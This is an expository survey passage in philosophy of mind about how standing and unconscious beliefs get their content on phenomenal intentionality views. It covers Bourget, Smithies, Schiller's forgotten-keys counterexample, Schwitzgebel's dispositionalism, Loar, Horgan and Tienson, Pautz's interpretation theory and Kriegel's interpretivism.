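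Bob's case also shows how little experience the strong thesis requires. Bourget contrasts his view with that of David Hume, who thought we build all our ideas by copying and combining simple sensory impressions. Bourget thinks we may also have experiences of causation, time passing and objects persisting, so our ideas of them need not come from colours and sounds. Because derivation can take so many forms, he thinks it plausible that experience directly presents only a small fraction of what we can think about.

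### Smithies on standing belief

Declan Smithies's account of standing belief resembles Bourget's account of the sleeper, but his argument starts from rationality. According to Pitt, Smithies argued in *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012) that a state can play a role in reasoning only if it is conscious or we can identify it by a content that a conscious state could also have. Beliefs meet this condition because they are dispositions to make conscious judgments, and they inherit the content of those judgments. On his view, beliefs themselves never become conscious, so he rejects the introspective reading of Searle's principle.

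According to a critic's comment in The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021), Smithies held in his 2019 book that to believe something is to be disposed to judge that it is so when one considers the question. By this definition, the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas, since he would judge that they do if he considered the question.

In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies revises this account and says that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced. He had earlier argued that the disposition is necessary for belief, and he now argues that it is also sufficient. He also used to deny that a conscious judgment is itself a belief, but now thinks that the sleeper's disposition and his waking conviction are two ways of believing the same thing. His reason is that both should fit the sleeper's evidence and other beliefs, and that any state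 to which these rational standards apply is a belief.

This conflicts with minimal functionalism. Smithies imagines a man, Karl, who feels convinced, against all the evidence, that an impostor has replaced his spouse. The feeling doesn't make Karl anxious, lead him to call the police, or have any of the other usual effects of a belief. Smithies says Karl believes it anyway, because otherwise we couldn't explain why he is irrational. Bourget thinks a feeling is not enough for belief. Someone might feel an urge to eat a piece of cake, but show every sign of loathing it and be deeply relieved when a neighbour takes it. Bourget says this person felt as if he wanted the cake but didn't, and that a claim can likewise feel right for a moment to someone who doesn't believe it.

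The disagreement matters little in the case of the sleeper, who feels nothing. Bourget notes that his conclusion would still follow if he counted some feelings as attitudes and restricted premise 2 to attitudes that are not experiences.

The appeal to rationality helps the derivativist in another way. If the sleeper is also disposed to feel convinced that monkeys dislike all fruit, there is something wrong with his beliefs even while he sleeps. This is easy to explain if the dispositions have conflicting contents, but it would be odd to say that something is wrong with two mere tendencies.

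Pitt thinks Smithies's account fails for the same reason as Searle's. If phenomenal character makes up the content of a conscious judgment, a state with no phenomenal character cannot have that content. Phenomenal character is intrinsic to a state, whereas being disposed to cause a judgment is only a relation to the judgment. So the sleeper's disposition can have at most "as-if" content, which Pitt says is no more content than as-if colour is colour. He accepts that the same argument applies to language, and holds that words have no meaning apart from our experience of them.

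If "content" means something that only an experience could have, Pitt is clearly right. But Bourget and Smithies accept only that experience is the source of all content, and Pitt's argument seems to assume the stronger thesis that all content consists of experience. The more interesting part of the objection is that the sleeper's belief and waking thought are supposed to have the same content, and it is hard to see how they could if the thought's content is one of its intrinsic features.

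Bourget can avoid this problem because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that an experience is a relation to something outside the mind, such as an abstract proposition. A thought and a disposition could then be related in different ways to the same proposition, that monkeys like bananas. But he has to believe in such propositions and explain how a disposition relates a sleeping man to one of them. Pitt cannot accept this answer because he denies that conscious content is relational.

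### Believing without grasping

Bourget's later work says more about how experience is involved in thought. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Bourget argues that people can believe something without grasping it. Someone who sees no colours might believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping this fact. Bourget thinks the difference lies in conscious experience, not in the ability to draw inferences. A related paper, *The Rational Role of Experience* (2017), distinguishes the contents we respond to when we reason from any other contents our thoughts may have.

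Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* (2025) extends this idea to standing beliefs. In his example, a twelve-year-old called Tara reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes it and can do calculations with it, but she doesn't fully grasp it until she sees a scale drawing. Afterwards she is disposed to recall the picture when she needs it, and this disposition gives her a partial grasp of the fact even when she isn't thinking about it. According to Bourget, a person grasps a thought to the extent that the thought consists of experiences, or dispositions to have experiences, that present the parts of its content or something close to them.

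He adds that the mere ability to have the right experience is not enough. He imagines a "cross-wired" person who can experience a certain content, but only when she is trying to think about something quite different. This ability doesn't help her grasp thoughts with that content. The disposition has to be part of what gives the thought its content. This is a useful correction to Searle, who says only that the brain state can cause the conscious thought. But then the disposition alone no longer explains the content, and Bourget doesn't say in detail what the right kind of connection is.

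Bourget's later work keeps the 2010 account of derivation and refers readers back to it, but it allows the content of the sleeper's belief to come from different sources. If the sleeper has seen monkeys eat bananas and would picture them when asked, his belief draws on his own experience. If he knows monkeys only as animals that people mention, he may have the same belief but hardly grasp it, and its content will depend more on other speakers. In 2025 Bourget suggests that experience presents, roughly, only the kinds of thing that our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about. He doubts that it presents even living things as biologists understand them, so the sleeper's waking thought about monkeys is probably derived in part.

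These dispositions usually work by retrieving experiences from memory, which gives Bourget a partial answer to a problem that Searle left open. The sleeper may never consciously think that monkeys don't like gravel, but he has seen gravel, and perhaps monkeys, and he would use memories of both if the question came up. His belief is therefore connected to actual experiences. But its content depends on how he would use them, so Bourget still has to explain why the belief already has that content during sleep.

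## Forgotten keys and denied prejudice: tests of belief as a disposition to judge

Searle and Bourget both connect the sleeper's belief with what he would consciously think if he were awake and the subject came up. If that is what a standing belief is, the same should hold for people going about their day, and Schiller argues that it doesn't. The claim under test is that someone who believes that p would judge that p if she considered whether p. Here she counts as considering whether p if the thought that p occurs to her, even if she doesn't deliberate.

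The conditional is about judging because a disposition merely to think that p is too weak. Schiller describes someone with an active imagination who often daydreams about flying from the office on the back of a dragon. This person is disposed to have a conscious thought with that content but doesn't believe that this will happen. Bourget's account already excludes the daydream because it requires a thought "with a certain conviction". Searle's formula, a capacity to cause conscious thoughts with the right aspectual shape, needs a similar condition. Schiller calls a thought with conviction a judgment. He borrows the philosopher Scott Soames's account, on which judging that a ball is red means thinking of it as red in a way that commits the thinker to its being so.

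The view is now that a person believes something exactly when she is disposed to judge it. Schiller offers a possible counterexample in which someone believes something she is not disposed to judge, and Christopher Peacocke offers one in which someone is disposed to judge something she does not believe.

### Tom's keys

Tom is riding an exercise bike at his university's gym and has put his office keys in its cupholder. Usually he pockets the keys when he finishes, walks across campus, unlocks his office and eats an energy bar he has left on his desk, hardly thinking about any of it. Today he sets off for his office but forgets the keys.

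Schiller argues that Tom believes the keys are in his pocket. Tom is intentionally walking to the office to open the door and get the energy bar, and he knows he needs the keys for this. An acquaintance who knew his routine could reasonably say he thinks he has them. But if someone now asks Tom whether he has his keys, he may realise at once, as people in this situation often do, that he left them at the gym, and add that he thought he had them. In that case, Tom believed that the keys were in his pocket but was disposed to judge that they were not.

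Tom might instead have answered that the keys were in his pocket, and discovered his mistake at the door. Schiller argues that we would credit him with the same belief either way. If so, what Tom believes does not depend on what he would judge, so his belief cannot get its content from a disposition to judge.

### Does Tom believe it?

A defender of the view can insist that Tom believes his keys are at the gym, since that is what he is disposed to judge. Schiller finds this unintuitive and points out that this supposed belief does not affect what Tom does, whereas he acts on the idea that the keys are in his pocket just as he would act on a belief.

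The reply is partly right, because Tom has the information. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes a similar case. Ben reads in an email that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and realises that he will have to go another way. The next day he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed but doesn't fully believe it, because knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Tom might likewise know where his keys are, because he could recall their location, without believing that they are there. But this would not help the disposition theorist, since it would separate the disposition to judge from belief. It would also cast doubt on the sleeper's belief that monkeys don't like gravel, because if being able to produce the right answer is not enough for belief in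 Tom's case, it may not be enough in the sleeper's.

Another reply is that Tom has no belief about where his keys are and is acting out of habit. Against this, Schiller describes ways Tom might depart from his routine that habit alone would not explain. He might decide to use the side door, which needs a key, instead of the front door, which doesn't. He might plan to fetch something from his car, whose key is on the same ring. If the office manager had told him to get his key copied the next time he was out with it, he might think he ought to do that before his snack.

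These examples are convincing, but they make the counterexample more delicate than it first looks. The more Tom's plans depend on having his keys, the more likely he is to think that he has them, and that thought is supposed to make him realise that he left them behind. So he has to rely on having his keys in his reasoning without ever thinking that he has them. This is possible, since people often rely on things they don't spell out.

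Schiller adds that if Tom is acting out of habit today, he must also be acting out of habit on days when he has his keys, since the two cases don't differ psychologically. This argument is weaker, because Tom would say on an ordinary day that he had his keys and would say today that he didn't. A disposition theorist will naturally count that as a psychological difference.

Some philosophers would say that Tom has a state that merely resembles belief. Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for habitual, automatic states that can conflict with a person's beliefs. For example, a man standing on a high glass floor trembles even though he believes it will hold him. Gendler holds that beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs in response to habit. Schiller replies that we hesitate to attribute a belief in such cases because the person sincerely endorses the opposite, whereas Tom doesn't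 endorse the opposite until someone asks him.

Schiller's other reply, which draws on Eric Mandelbaum, matters more for the phenomenal intentionality theory. An alief is either a habit or a state with content. If it is a habit, it doesn't explain Tom's behaviour. If it has content, the theorist still faces the original problem of explaining how a state that involves no experience comes to be about keys. There are also independent doubts about the category. J. Robert Thompson argues that belief and other familiar kinds of state can explain what alief is meant to explain, and Schwitzgebel thinks that Gendler's contrast is too sharp, since habits often respond to evidence. When Schwitzgebel starts parking in a new lot, for example, the direction he automatically walks when he leaves the office changes too, sometimes at once.

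The most promising reply is that Tom was disposed to judge that his keys were in his pocket until considering the question changed him. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the event that should trigger it removes it instead. For example, a live wire might be connected to a device that cuts the current as soon as anything touches the wire. Schiller answers that cases like the wire's involve a mechanism distinct from the trigger, as the device is distinct from the touch. In Tom's case, considering the question is both the trigger and what changes him. Schiller doubts that Tom was ever disposed to make a judgment if trying to make it changes what he would judge.

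This answer seems too quick. Tom remembers the cupholder after hearing the question and before answering it, and remembering is a separate event from hearing. Schiller also grants that someone may believe a thing that careful reflection would lead her to give up, and sets such cases aside by defining "consider" to exclude careful reflection. But remembering changes Tom's judgment in a second, as reflection might in an hour, and it is hard to see why the speed should matter. Golob, in *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, cites a related warning from Shah and Velleman that if someone wants to know whether she already believes something, reasoning about it afresh may alter the state she is trying to check. This resembles Mendelovici's refrigerator worry, except that here checking may remove the state rather than produce it.

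The conditional as it stands is false of Tom, so this reply requires the disposition theorist to say that Tom would judge that the keys were in his pocket if his memory didn't interfere. Smithies similarly says that repression or self-deception can mask a disposition to feel convinced. But the main evidence that Tom has this hidden disposition is that he is walking to his office without his keys, which suggests that behaving like this may be part of what his belief consists in.

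### Sincere denials

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Peacocke's objection with someone who claims not to be sexist and tends to have non-sexist thoughts, but behaves in demonstrably sexist ways. We would naturally say that this person has unconscious sexist beliefs. Peacocke's own example from 1998, which Golob quotes, is about hiring. A woman judges, for excellent reasons, that undergraduate degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own, yet her hiring decisions and recommendations may show that she doesn't really believe this.

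Peacocke's woman is disposed to make a judgment but lacks the belief, so the disposition is not sufficient for belief. The person in the encyclopedia's version also has a sexist belief that she is not disposed to judge true, so the disposition is not necessary either. The second conclusion is harder to establish, because people can fail to act on a belief without holding the opposite one.

The reply that best handled Tom's case does not work for the woman who hires. Once Tom answers the question, he goes back for his keys, but however often she considers hers, she will keep giving the same sincere answer and making the same decisions.

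According to *two roles for belief attribution* (2017), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, when we say that a colleague believes that class starts at two, we imply both that she would say so and that she will try to turn up at two. Usually both are true, but sometimes only one is. Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, uses "intellectualism" for the view that speech and conscious judgment should take priority in such cases. Searle's and Bourget's accounts lean toward this view.

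Smithies defends the intellectualist verdict using an example of Schwitzgebel's. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when other students do. Smithies says that she still believes in equality, because she means what she says, knows that it is true, and is responding rationally to the evidence. He adds that crediting her with the belief doesn't excuse her, because it lets us criticise her for failing to act on it.

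This answers the charge that the disposition isn't sufficient for belief, but it doesn't explain Juliet's prejudice. Smithies suggests that she also has beliefs about particular people that conflict with her general belief. A disposition theorist can build on this and say that her prejudice consists partly of dispositions to make conscious judgments about individuals, and that she has no general belief in inequality. That seems plausible for Juliet, but it would not cover someone who always ranked foreign applicants last without ever consciously thinking less of them.

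### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to match well enough a cluster of dispositions that we associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and to infer that there is something in the fridge. Some of these dispositions are behavioural, some are phenomenal (dispositions to have certain experiences), and some are cognitive, such as the disposition to draw conclusions. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, just as no single tendency is necessary or sufficient for being hot-tempered.

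A person can fail to show a disposition without lacking it. A man who is stingy with his beer may not offer any to a guest, but this doesn't count against his believing that he has some. Schwitzgebel also excuses people whose minds have temporarily shut down, so on his account a sleeper still believes that monkeys like bananas. If he were awake, he would say so, expect a monkey to take a banana, and be surprised if it refused.

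When someone has only some of the relevant dispositions, Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing, which is different from being unsure. Juliet feels no doubt when she argues for equality, but her reactions don't fit what she says. If someone wanted to know which side she would take in a debate, Schwitzgebel would say that she believes in equality. But if one black student were advising another about taking her class, it would be fair to say that she doesn't. A careful answer would describe her dispositions, and there is no further fact about what she really believes.

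Other philosophers want a definite answer. Some say that Juliet believes what she judges, some that she believes what her behaviour suggests, some that she switches between the two, and some that she believes both. The switching view has trouble accounting for standing beliefs, because it leaves open what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. Schwitzgebel thinks that saying she believes both is no clearer than calling a computer both reliable and unreliable.

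His account deals easily with Tom, who has many of the dispositions that go with believing that his keys are in his pocket. Tom's disposition to deny it if asked counts against the belief but doesn't rule it out. Schiller agrees that a view which includes behavioural dispositions avoids his counterexample. He is less sure that a phenomenal intentionality theorist can use in-between belief.

### Whether the theory can adopt the cluster

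Schwitzgebel wants to say when it is right to attribute a belief. He freely mentions other beliefs in doing so, because he isn't trying to explain belief in terms of anything more basic. A derivativist is trying to do that, so she cannot simply adopt his list of dispositions. She has to explain why those dispositions amount to a belief about beer, and why that depends on experience.

The cluster can include behavioural dispositions, since the moderate thesis requires only that experience contribute to the content of a belief. But if no single disposition is necessary, a creature might match the cluster well enough through behaviour and inference alone, without being disposed to have any experiences. Its own experience would then contribute nothing to the content of its belief. The derivativist could rule this out by requiring some phenomenal dispositions, but this would make the account less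 flexible.

A better option might be for conscious thoughts to fix what a belief is about and for the wider cluster to settle whether the person holds it. This fits Peacocke's example. The woman's conscious judgments give her a thought about foreign degrees, and her hiring decisions show that she doesn't fully believe it. This option is also in the spirit of Bourget's minimal functionalism, on which no state is a belief in isolation.

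Tom's case is harder for the disposition view to accommodate, but not impossible. Even when he judges that his keys are not in his pocket, he thinks of them as being there in order to deny it, so he can have a conscious thought with the right content without endorsing it. This does not explain why his walk across campus should be associated with that content rather than another, such as that the keys are in his bag or that someone will let him in. The obvious answer is that believing the keys are in his pocket would make the best sense of everything he does, but this answer adds a standard of interpretation that the simple disposition view did not contain.

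Kriegel's account has such a standard. Schiller nevertheless groups Kriegel with Searle and Bourget, as taking standing states to be dispositions to have conscious thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view differently, saying that a state has a derived content if an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe that content to it. The relevant experiences are then the interpreter's, not Tom's. The interpreter would consider many facts, including what Tom would say about his keys and his choice of the side door, so Tom's case is a counterexample to the simple view but not to Kriegel's.

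## Loar, Horgan and Tienson, and Pautz: content fixed by a network around experience

Tom's forgotten keys are a problem for any account that, like Searle's, Bourget's or Smithies's, pairs a standing belief with a single conscious thought or conviction. Other philosophers explain a belief's content by its place among all the person's mental states, some of which are experiences. Byrne (2013), reviewing the collection *Phenomenal Intentionality*, discusses Tim Crane's claim that beliefs are never conscious, and says it is unclear what could motivate grounding their intentionality in the phenomenology of other states. One motive is that such grounding might explain how the sleeper can believe that monkeys don't like gravel, though he has never had that thought.

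### Loar's lateral connections

Loar thinks that only perceptual and other sensory states have phenomenal intentionality. Words and images may accompany a conscious thought about monkeys, but they are too meagre to determine everything the thought means. In 2003 he therefore held that much of a thought's content comes from its "lateral connections" to other mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same idea covers standing beliefs, which have their content because they are suitably connected to many experiences. The sleeper's belief is linked to his other beliefs about fruit and animals and to his ability to recognise a banana, and through these to experiences of curved yellow things.

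Loar rejected the functionalist version of this view, which keeps the whole network but leaves out the experiences, so that causal interactions between brain states give rise to content by themselves. He wanted a kind of content that helps to determine what a thought refers to but doesn't consist in reference to external things. He argued that experiences supply it because they already purport to refer to something, whether or not anything is there. On this view, the sleeper's network is about the world because parts of it are directed at the world from the start.

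The weak point is the phrase "suitably connected". One person may associate monkeys with the zoo and another may associate them with stolen sunglasses, yet both can believe that monkeys like bananas. If every connection contributes to content, people will hardly ever believe the same thing. If only some contribute, a defender of Loar's view has to say which ones.

### Horgan and Tienson's duplicates

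Horgan and Tienson argued in 2002 that a lifetime of experience settles much of what a person believes. They consider phenomenal duplicates, creatures who have exactly the same experiences throughout their existence. As the encyclopedia reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. Phenomenal duplicates share many perceptual contents.
2. So they have the same perceptual beliefs.
3. So they share many of their non-perceptual beliefs.

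The starting point is the assumption that an experience's content is inseparable from its phenomenal character. Horgan and Tienson support this by describing what it is like to see a red pen on a table. The red appears as a property of an object, and the object appears at some place in a room.

To get from perception to perceptual belief, they assume that there is also something it is like to accept a content as true. On this view, a creature has perceptual beliefs if it has a vast number of perceptual experiences, and feelings of accepting some of their contents and rejecting others. Bourget would deny that such feelings are enough for belief.

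The move to non-perceptual beliefs is the most contested. Horgan and Tienson assume that thinking has a rich phenomenology of its own, so that there is something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner. Neither Loar's view of thought nor Pautz's allows for this.

Even if all this is right, the argument establishes only the weak thesis, as the encyclopedia notes. Horgan and Tienson also leave standing states outside the scope of their theory, which seems wise. Suppose the sleeper has a phenomenal duplicate who has also just fallen asleep. During the night, a stroke destroys everything the duplicate ever learned about monkeys, and both men die before waking. Their experiences match from birth to death, but after the stroke only the sleeper was at all disposed to think or act as if monkeys like bananas. It seems that only he still believed it. A standing belief therefore depends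 on something besides the person's actual experiences, which the moderate thesis permits.

### Whether links can pass content on

Horgan and George Graham later considered a proposal that brings in the rest of the network. As Pitt describes it, conscious states serve as "anchor points" whose contents are already settled. An unconscious state has whatever content makes the transitions between states appropriate to the contents of the anchor points. This would cover beliefs so deeply repressed that they can't become conscious, which Horgan and Graham think Searle can't account for.

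Suppose the sleeper, when awake, thinks that the animal in front of him is a monkey and then thinks that it would like a banana. This transition makes sense if the unconscious state that led him from one thought to the other means that monkeys like bananas, but not if it means that monkeys hate bananas. However, it makes equally good sense if the state means that monkeys and lemurs like bananas. Other transitions will rule out some alternatives, but perhaps never enough to leave only one. Horgan and Graham recognise that the need for a unique interpretation is a problem for the proposal.

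Pitt thinks even a unique interpretation wouldn't help, because interpreting a state or linking it to others doesn't change its intrinsic character. Like his criticism of Smithies, this objection assumes that a state's content has to be intrinsic to it.

Mendelovici has a related objection that doesn't obviously need this assumption. Woodward (2019), in *Primer, Proposal, and Paradigm*, reports her view that causal connections can't pass intentionality between states any more than they can create it. This is awkward for Loar. He agrees that causal connections among brain states don't create content by themselves, so it is fair to ask why they would be any better at transmitting it.

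Woodward replies that unconscious beliefs play a part in inference that is hard to explain unless they have content. In one experiment, people heard a sentence containing a garbled word that ended in "eel". They reported hearing "wheel" when the sentence was about an axle and "peel" when it was about an orange. They seem to have inferred the word from what they knew about axles and oranges without thinking about it. Woodward suggests that consciousness "programs" the brain, in that conscious thinking produces neural structures that encode its contents and mimic the inferential role those contents have in conscious thought.

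This is only a sketch, as Woodward says, and it mainly explains how a neural structure could come to behave as if it had content. Mendelovici could accept that much. But the difficulty may come from the metaphor of passing something along. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, although nothing travels from him to her. If having a certain content can be a relational fact of this kind, the links don't have to pass anything along.

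### Lewis's question about Karl

Pautz's theory assigns beliefs to the whole person, so no inner state has to receive content from another. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, takes the idea from David Lewis. In 1974 Lewis asked how far the non-intentional facts about a man called Karl (not the Karl in Smithies's example) determine what he believes and wants. Lewis's answer is, roughly, that Karl has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of him.

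Many interpretations fit what Karl does. Suppose he sees a rock flying towards his head and moves out of the way. He may believe that the rock is coming and want to avoid it. Or he may believe that it is moving away, want it to hit him, and think that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. Both interpretations predict the same movement. Lewis rejects the second because it makes Karl needlessly irrational. Karl's experience of a rock coming towards him is a reason to believe that one is, and it is unreasonable to want a rock to hit one's head.

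Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, reads Lewis's view as "global descriptivism". On this view, the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is, roughly, the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. Pautz's reading instead emphasizes reasons. The difference matters for a brain in a void that happens to have all of Karl's experiences. Nearly all its beliefs would be false, but they would be reasonable given its experiences, so an interpretation that aims at reasonableness can credit it with them.

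### Pautz's best systems theory

Pautz begins with sensory experiences with thin contents. They present colours, shapes, movements and bodily feelings, but not tomatoes or democracies. Karl's brain determines which experiences he has, and being conscious of a colour isn't the same as tracking anything in the environment.

These experiences give Karl reasons. If he seems to see something red and round, he has some reason to believe that a red, round thing is there. His past experiences also support generalisations, such as that all emeralds are green. A severe pain gives him a reason to want it to stop.

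The best interpretations of Karl are the sets of beliefs and desires that make him as rational as possible overall, given his history of experiences and his resulting dispositions to act. Being rational includes responding to the reasons his experiences give him, having beliefs that fit together, and acting in ways that serve his desires. Karl has a belief if all the best interpretations include it, and he has it because they include it.

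The word "all" matters when interpretations tie. Suppose Karl has no language and repeatedly strings three shells together to make necklaces. He can see that there are three, so the best interpretation is that he believes there are three. Now suppose a mechanism in his brain makes him wave his arms whenever he faces a pile of exactly 167 shells. We could interpret him as believing that there are 167 shells and wanting to wave at 167, or as believing that there are 168 and wanting to wave at 168. His experience doesn't favour either interpretation, so he has neither belief.

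On Pautz's view, one interpretation of Karl can be the best even if nobody has thought of it, just as one route between two towns can be the shortest even if nobody has measured it. The experiences that matter for Pautz are Karl's own, whereas Kriegel appeals to the conscious ascriptions of an ideal interpreter.

Pautz admits that the theory "is up to its ears in normativity", because it takes facts about reasons for granted, and he is not especially concerned to explain those facts in other terms. To avoid circularity, though, he has to say what counts as an action without mentioning beliefs and desires. He suggests that Karl's actions are the things Karl experiences himself as making happen.

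Lewis's approach doesn't by itself favour the phenomenal intentionality theory. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams combines it with a tracking account of experience. Pautz objects with a story about a baby whose parents come from different planets. The same brain state has the function of tracking blue in the father's population and yellow in the mother's. The baby, born without eyes, goes into this state and hallucinates a colour. A tracking theorist seems forced to say there is no fact about whether the hallucination is bluish or yellowish, which Pautz finds incoherent. Whether or not this objection succeeds, it concerns the source of the reasons, and Williams and Pautz could agree about what the sleeper believes.

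Pautz called an earlier version of the view "phenomenal functionalism". The encyclopedia lists him as defending the moderate thesis, or something close to it, in work from 2010 to 2024, including his book *Perception* (2020). Yet in 2021 he argues against what he calls the phenomenal intentionality program, targeting the idea that thoughts are special non-sensory experiences, which Horgan and Tienson rely on.

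Pautz has his own version of Horgan and Tienson's argument about duplicates. Twin Karl shares all of Karl's sensory and emotional experiences and all his functional and behavioural dispositions. Pautz can't conceive of Twin Karl secretly believing the opposite of everything Karl believes. Adding the dispositions deals with the case of the man who has a stroke, because he no longer counts as a duplicate. Horgan replies that such a twin might merely manipulate symbols without understanding them. Pautz answers by building up understanding in small steps. Karl learns to string three shells together, then to indicate 29 by pointing at his big toe, then to use numerals and "plus", and he never seems to need a wholly new kind of experience.

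### What the sleeper believes

Suppose the sleeper has watched monkeys grab bananas and, on waking, would be disposed to take some to the zoo as a treat for them. If he believed monkeys hate bananas, he would be ignoring his evidence and choosing a poor way to please them. On the best interpretation, he believes monkeys like bananas.

The theory also gives a good account of his belief about gravel. He has seen gravel, he has seen what animals eat, and he would never offer gravel to a monkey. Bourget left open why this belief already has its content during sleep. Pautz can say that it has its content then because a certain interpretation of the man is already the best one, given experiences he has actually had.

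But the appeal to a "history of experiences" raises a difficulty. Pautz says that, in the absence of contrary dispositions to act, Karl automatically counts as believing what he experiences. The man who had the stroke saw the same monkeys as the sleeper, and he isn't disposed to do anything that suggests he thinks they dislike bananas, so Pautz's account seems to imply that he keeps his belief. Pautz could count only the experiences a person remembers, but remembering something while asleep is itself a standing state of the kind the theory is supposed to explain. He would do better to require positive dispositions to act on a belief, though a belief about something remote may affect hardly anything a person does.

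Pautz thinks that people can have beliefs that go far beyond what experience can support, such as beliefs about large exact numbers or quantum mechanics, only by understanding and accepting sentences about those subjects. Monkeys and bananas are probably familiar enough that the sleeper can have beliefs about them without accepting sentences. But if he also believes that bananas contain potassium, he believes it because he accepts a sentence. He isn't saying or hearing that sentence while he sleeps, so his acceptance must be a standing state too. Pautz grants that he has no general account of acceptance that doesn't mention belief, so this part of the explanation is unfinished.

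### Irrational believers

Pautz argues that people can have crazy beliefs even if the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes him most rational, because the best interpretation minimises irrationality and needn't remove it. If someone with a mental illness regularly acts in ways that clash with his experiences, the best interpretation will include beliefs that go against his evidence.

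Accepting sentences allows a wider range of beliefs. People with Cotard's syndrome say that they are dead, and Pautz thinks that such a person can believe it by accepting the sentence "I'm dead". The two ways of believing can also conflict. Suppose Karl hallucinates a face and acts afraid, but knows that he is hallucinating and accepts that no face is there. Pautz says that Karl believes without language that a face is there, and also believes through language that there isn't one.

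This solution doesn't seem to work for Peacocke's woman, whose hiring doesn't fit what she sincerely says about foreign degrees. University degrees are surely too abstract for Karl to have had beliefs about them before he had language. So on Pautz's account, the woman can believe that foreign degrees are worse only by accepting a sentence that says so, and she rejects every such sentence. Pautz could say that she doesn't fully accept the sentence she utters, since accepting a sentence often involves a disposition to use it in reasoning and planning. That would explain why she doesn't quite believe that the degrees are equal, but it wouldn't give her the belief that foreign degrees are worse.

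Lennon (2025), in *Cognitive Phenomenology*, attacks the link between rationality and content. Pautz argued that if thoughts were special experiences, a man ducking to avoid a rock could be judging that there was only a stationary cube in front of him, which Pautz considers impossible. Lennon argues that such mismatches are possible, though remote from anything that actually happens. Someone could think that it is raining while picturing sunshine and behaving as if it were sunny. If so, the content of a thought doesn't have to fit the rest of the person's mind, and no theory that imposes rationality on content can be right.

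Lennon's cases are about conscious thoughts, though, and it is harder to imagine a standing belief so cut off from everything else. Kriegel suggested to Pautz that the man might have the stray thought about the cube and also believe, in something like Pautz's sense, that a rock is coming. Pautz still finds the stray thought impossible. But someone who allowed it could keep Pautz's account of the sleeper, who isn't having any thoughts.

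## Kriegel: content assigned by an ideal interpreter

Like Pautz, Kriegel explains unconscious beliefs by interpretation, but he thinks the interpretation has to be a conscious thought. On Pautz's theory, nobody ever has to think of the best interpretation of the sleeper. On Kriegel's, roughly, the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas because an ideal interpreter who studied him would consciously judge that he believes this.

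Kriegel calls this view interpretivism. He set it out in 2011 in the book *The Sources of Intentionality* and the paper *Cognitive Phenomenology as the Basis of Unconscious Content*. According to Maher's review, the book traces intentionality to two sources, conscious experience and the ability to interpret things fruitfully. Interpreting anything requires conscious experience, so experience is the ultimate source.

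Interpretivism covers only states that are not experiences. Kriegel offers two theories of experience itself and combines interpretivism with each in turn. On the first, to be directed at a banana is to be conscious in a certain way rather than to stand in a relation to anything. On the second, an experience has its content because a further mental state tracks it as tracking something. Orlando (2012), in a longer review also titled *The Sources of Intentionality*, reports that Kriegel mildly prefers the second because it fits better with natural science.

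### Kriegel's case against the alternatives

Kriegel rejects three other views of unconscious states before he defends his own. They are eliminativism, Searle's connection principle, which he calls "potentialism", and the network views of Loar and of Horgan and Graham, which he takes to rest on inferential links and calls "inferentialism". In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes all of these without arguing for any, but his descriptions show what each has trouble covering.

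Potentialism has trouble with early vision. The vision scientist David Marr proposed that the visual system makes a sketch of the depth and slant of visible surfaces before it recognises any objects. Kriegel, following Martin Davies, remarks that such sketches are not even potentially conscious in any intuitive sense. Searle would say that they have no content, but if they do, they must get it in some way that his principle doesn't describe.

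Words and pictures are a problem for both potentialism and inferentialism. A painting of a fox could never become conscious, and it has no inferential connections to anyone's thoughts. So both views need a second theory for representations outside the mind. Searle could borrow one from Paul Grice, who held that words get their meaning from what speakers intend by them. Interpretivism needs no second theory, because an interpreter can ascribe content to a painting as easily as to a belief.

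This is an advantage, but perhaps not a large one, because words and unconscious beliefs are quite different and might well get their content in different ways. Inferentialism also does better than potentialism with Marr's sketches, which are part of a system that produces conscious experiences.

Kriegel can reply to the eliminativist by appealing to how we acquire the concept of intentionality. He thinks we get it by observing our own conscious experiences, which are the only instances we ever observe directly. According to Maher, Kriegel allows the concept to extend to anything suitably similar or properly related to those instances. An eliminativist can accept this and still doubt that the sleeper's belief is related in the right way. After all, a diet isn't itself in good health, though we call it healthy because of its effects on people.

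### The definition

In the simplest version of Kriegel's account, an unconscious state has a certain content just in case an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe that content to it. Pitt quotes the full version from the 2011 paper, which holds that an unconscious item x has content C if and only if there could be an ideal interpreter N, and conditions K, such that x would elicit in N, under K, a conscious state with the content that x has C. Kriegel takes this to hold however the actual world turns out to be.

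Having unconscious content is therefore a response-dependent property, like being funny. On one plausible view, a joke is funny because it is disposed to amuse people under suitable conditions, so it is funny even before anyone hears it. Likewise, Kriegel requires only that the sleeper's state be disposed to elicit the right interpretation, not that it ever does.

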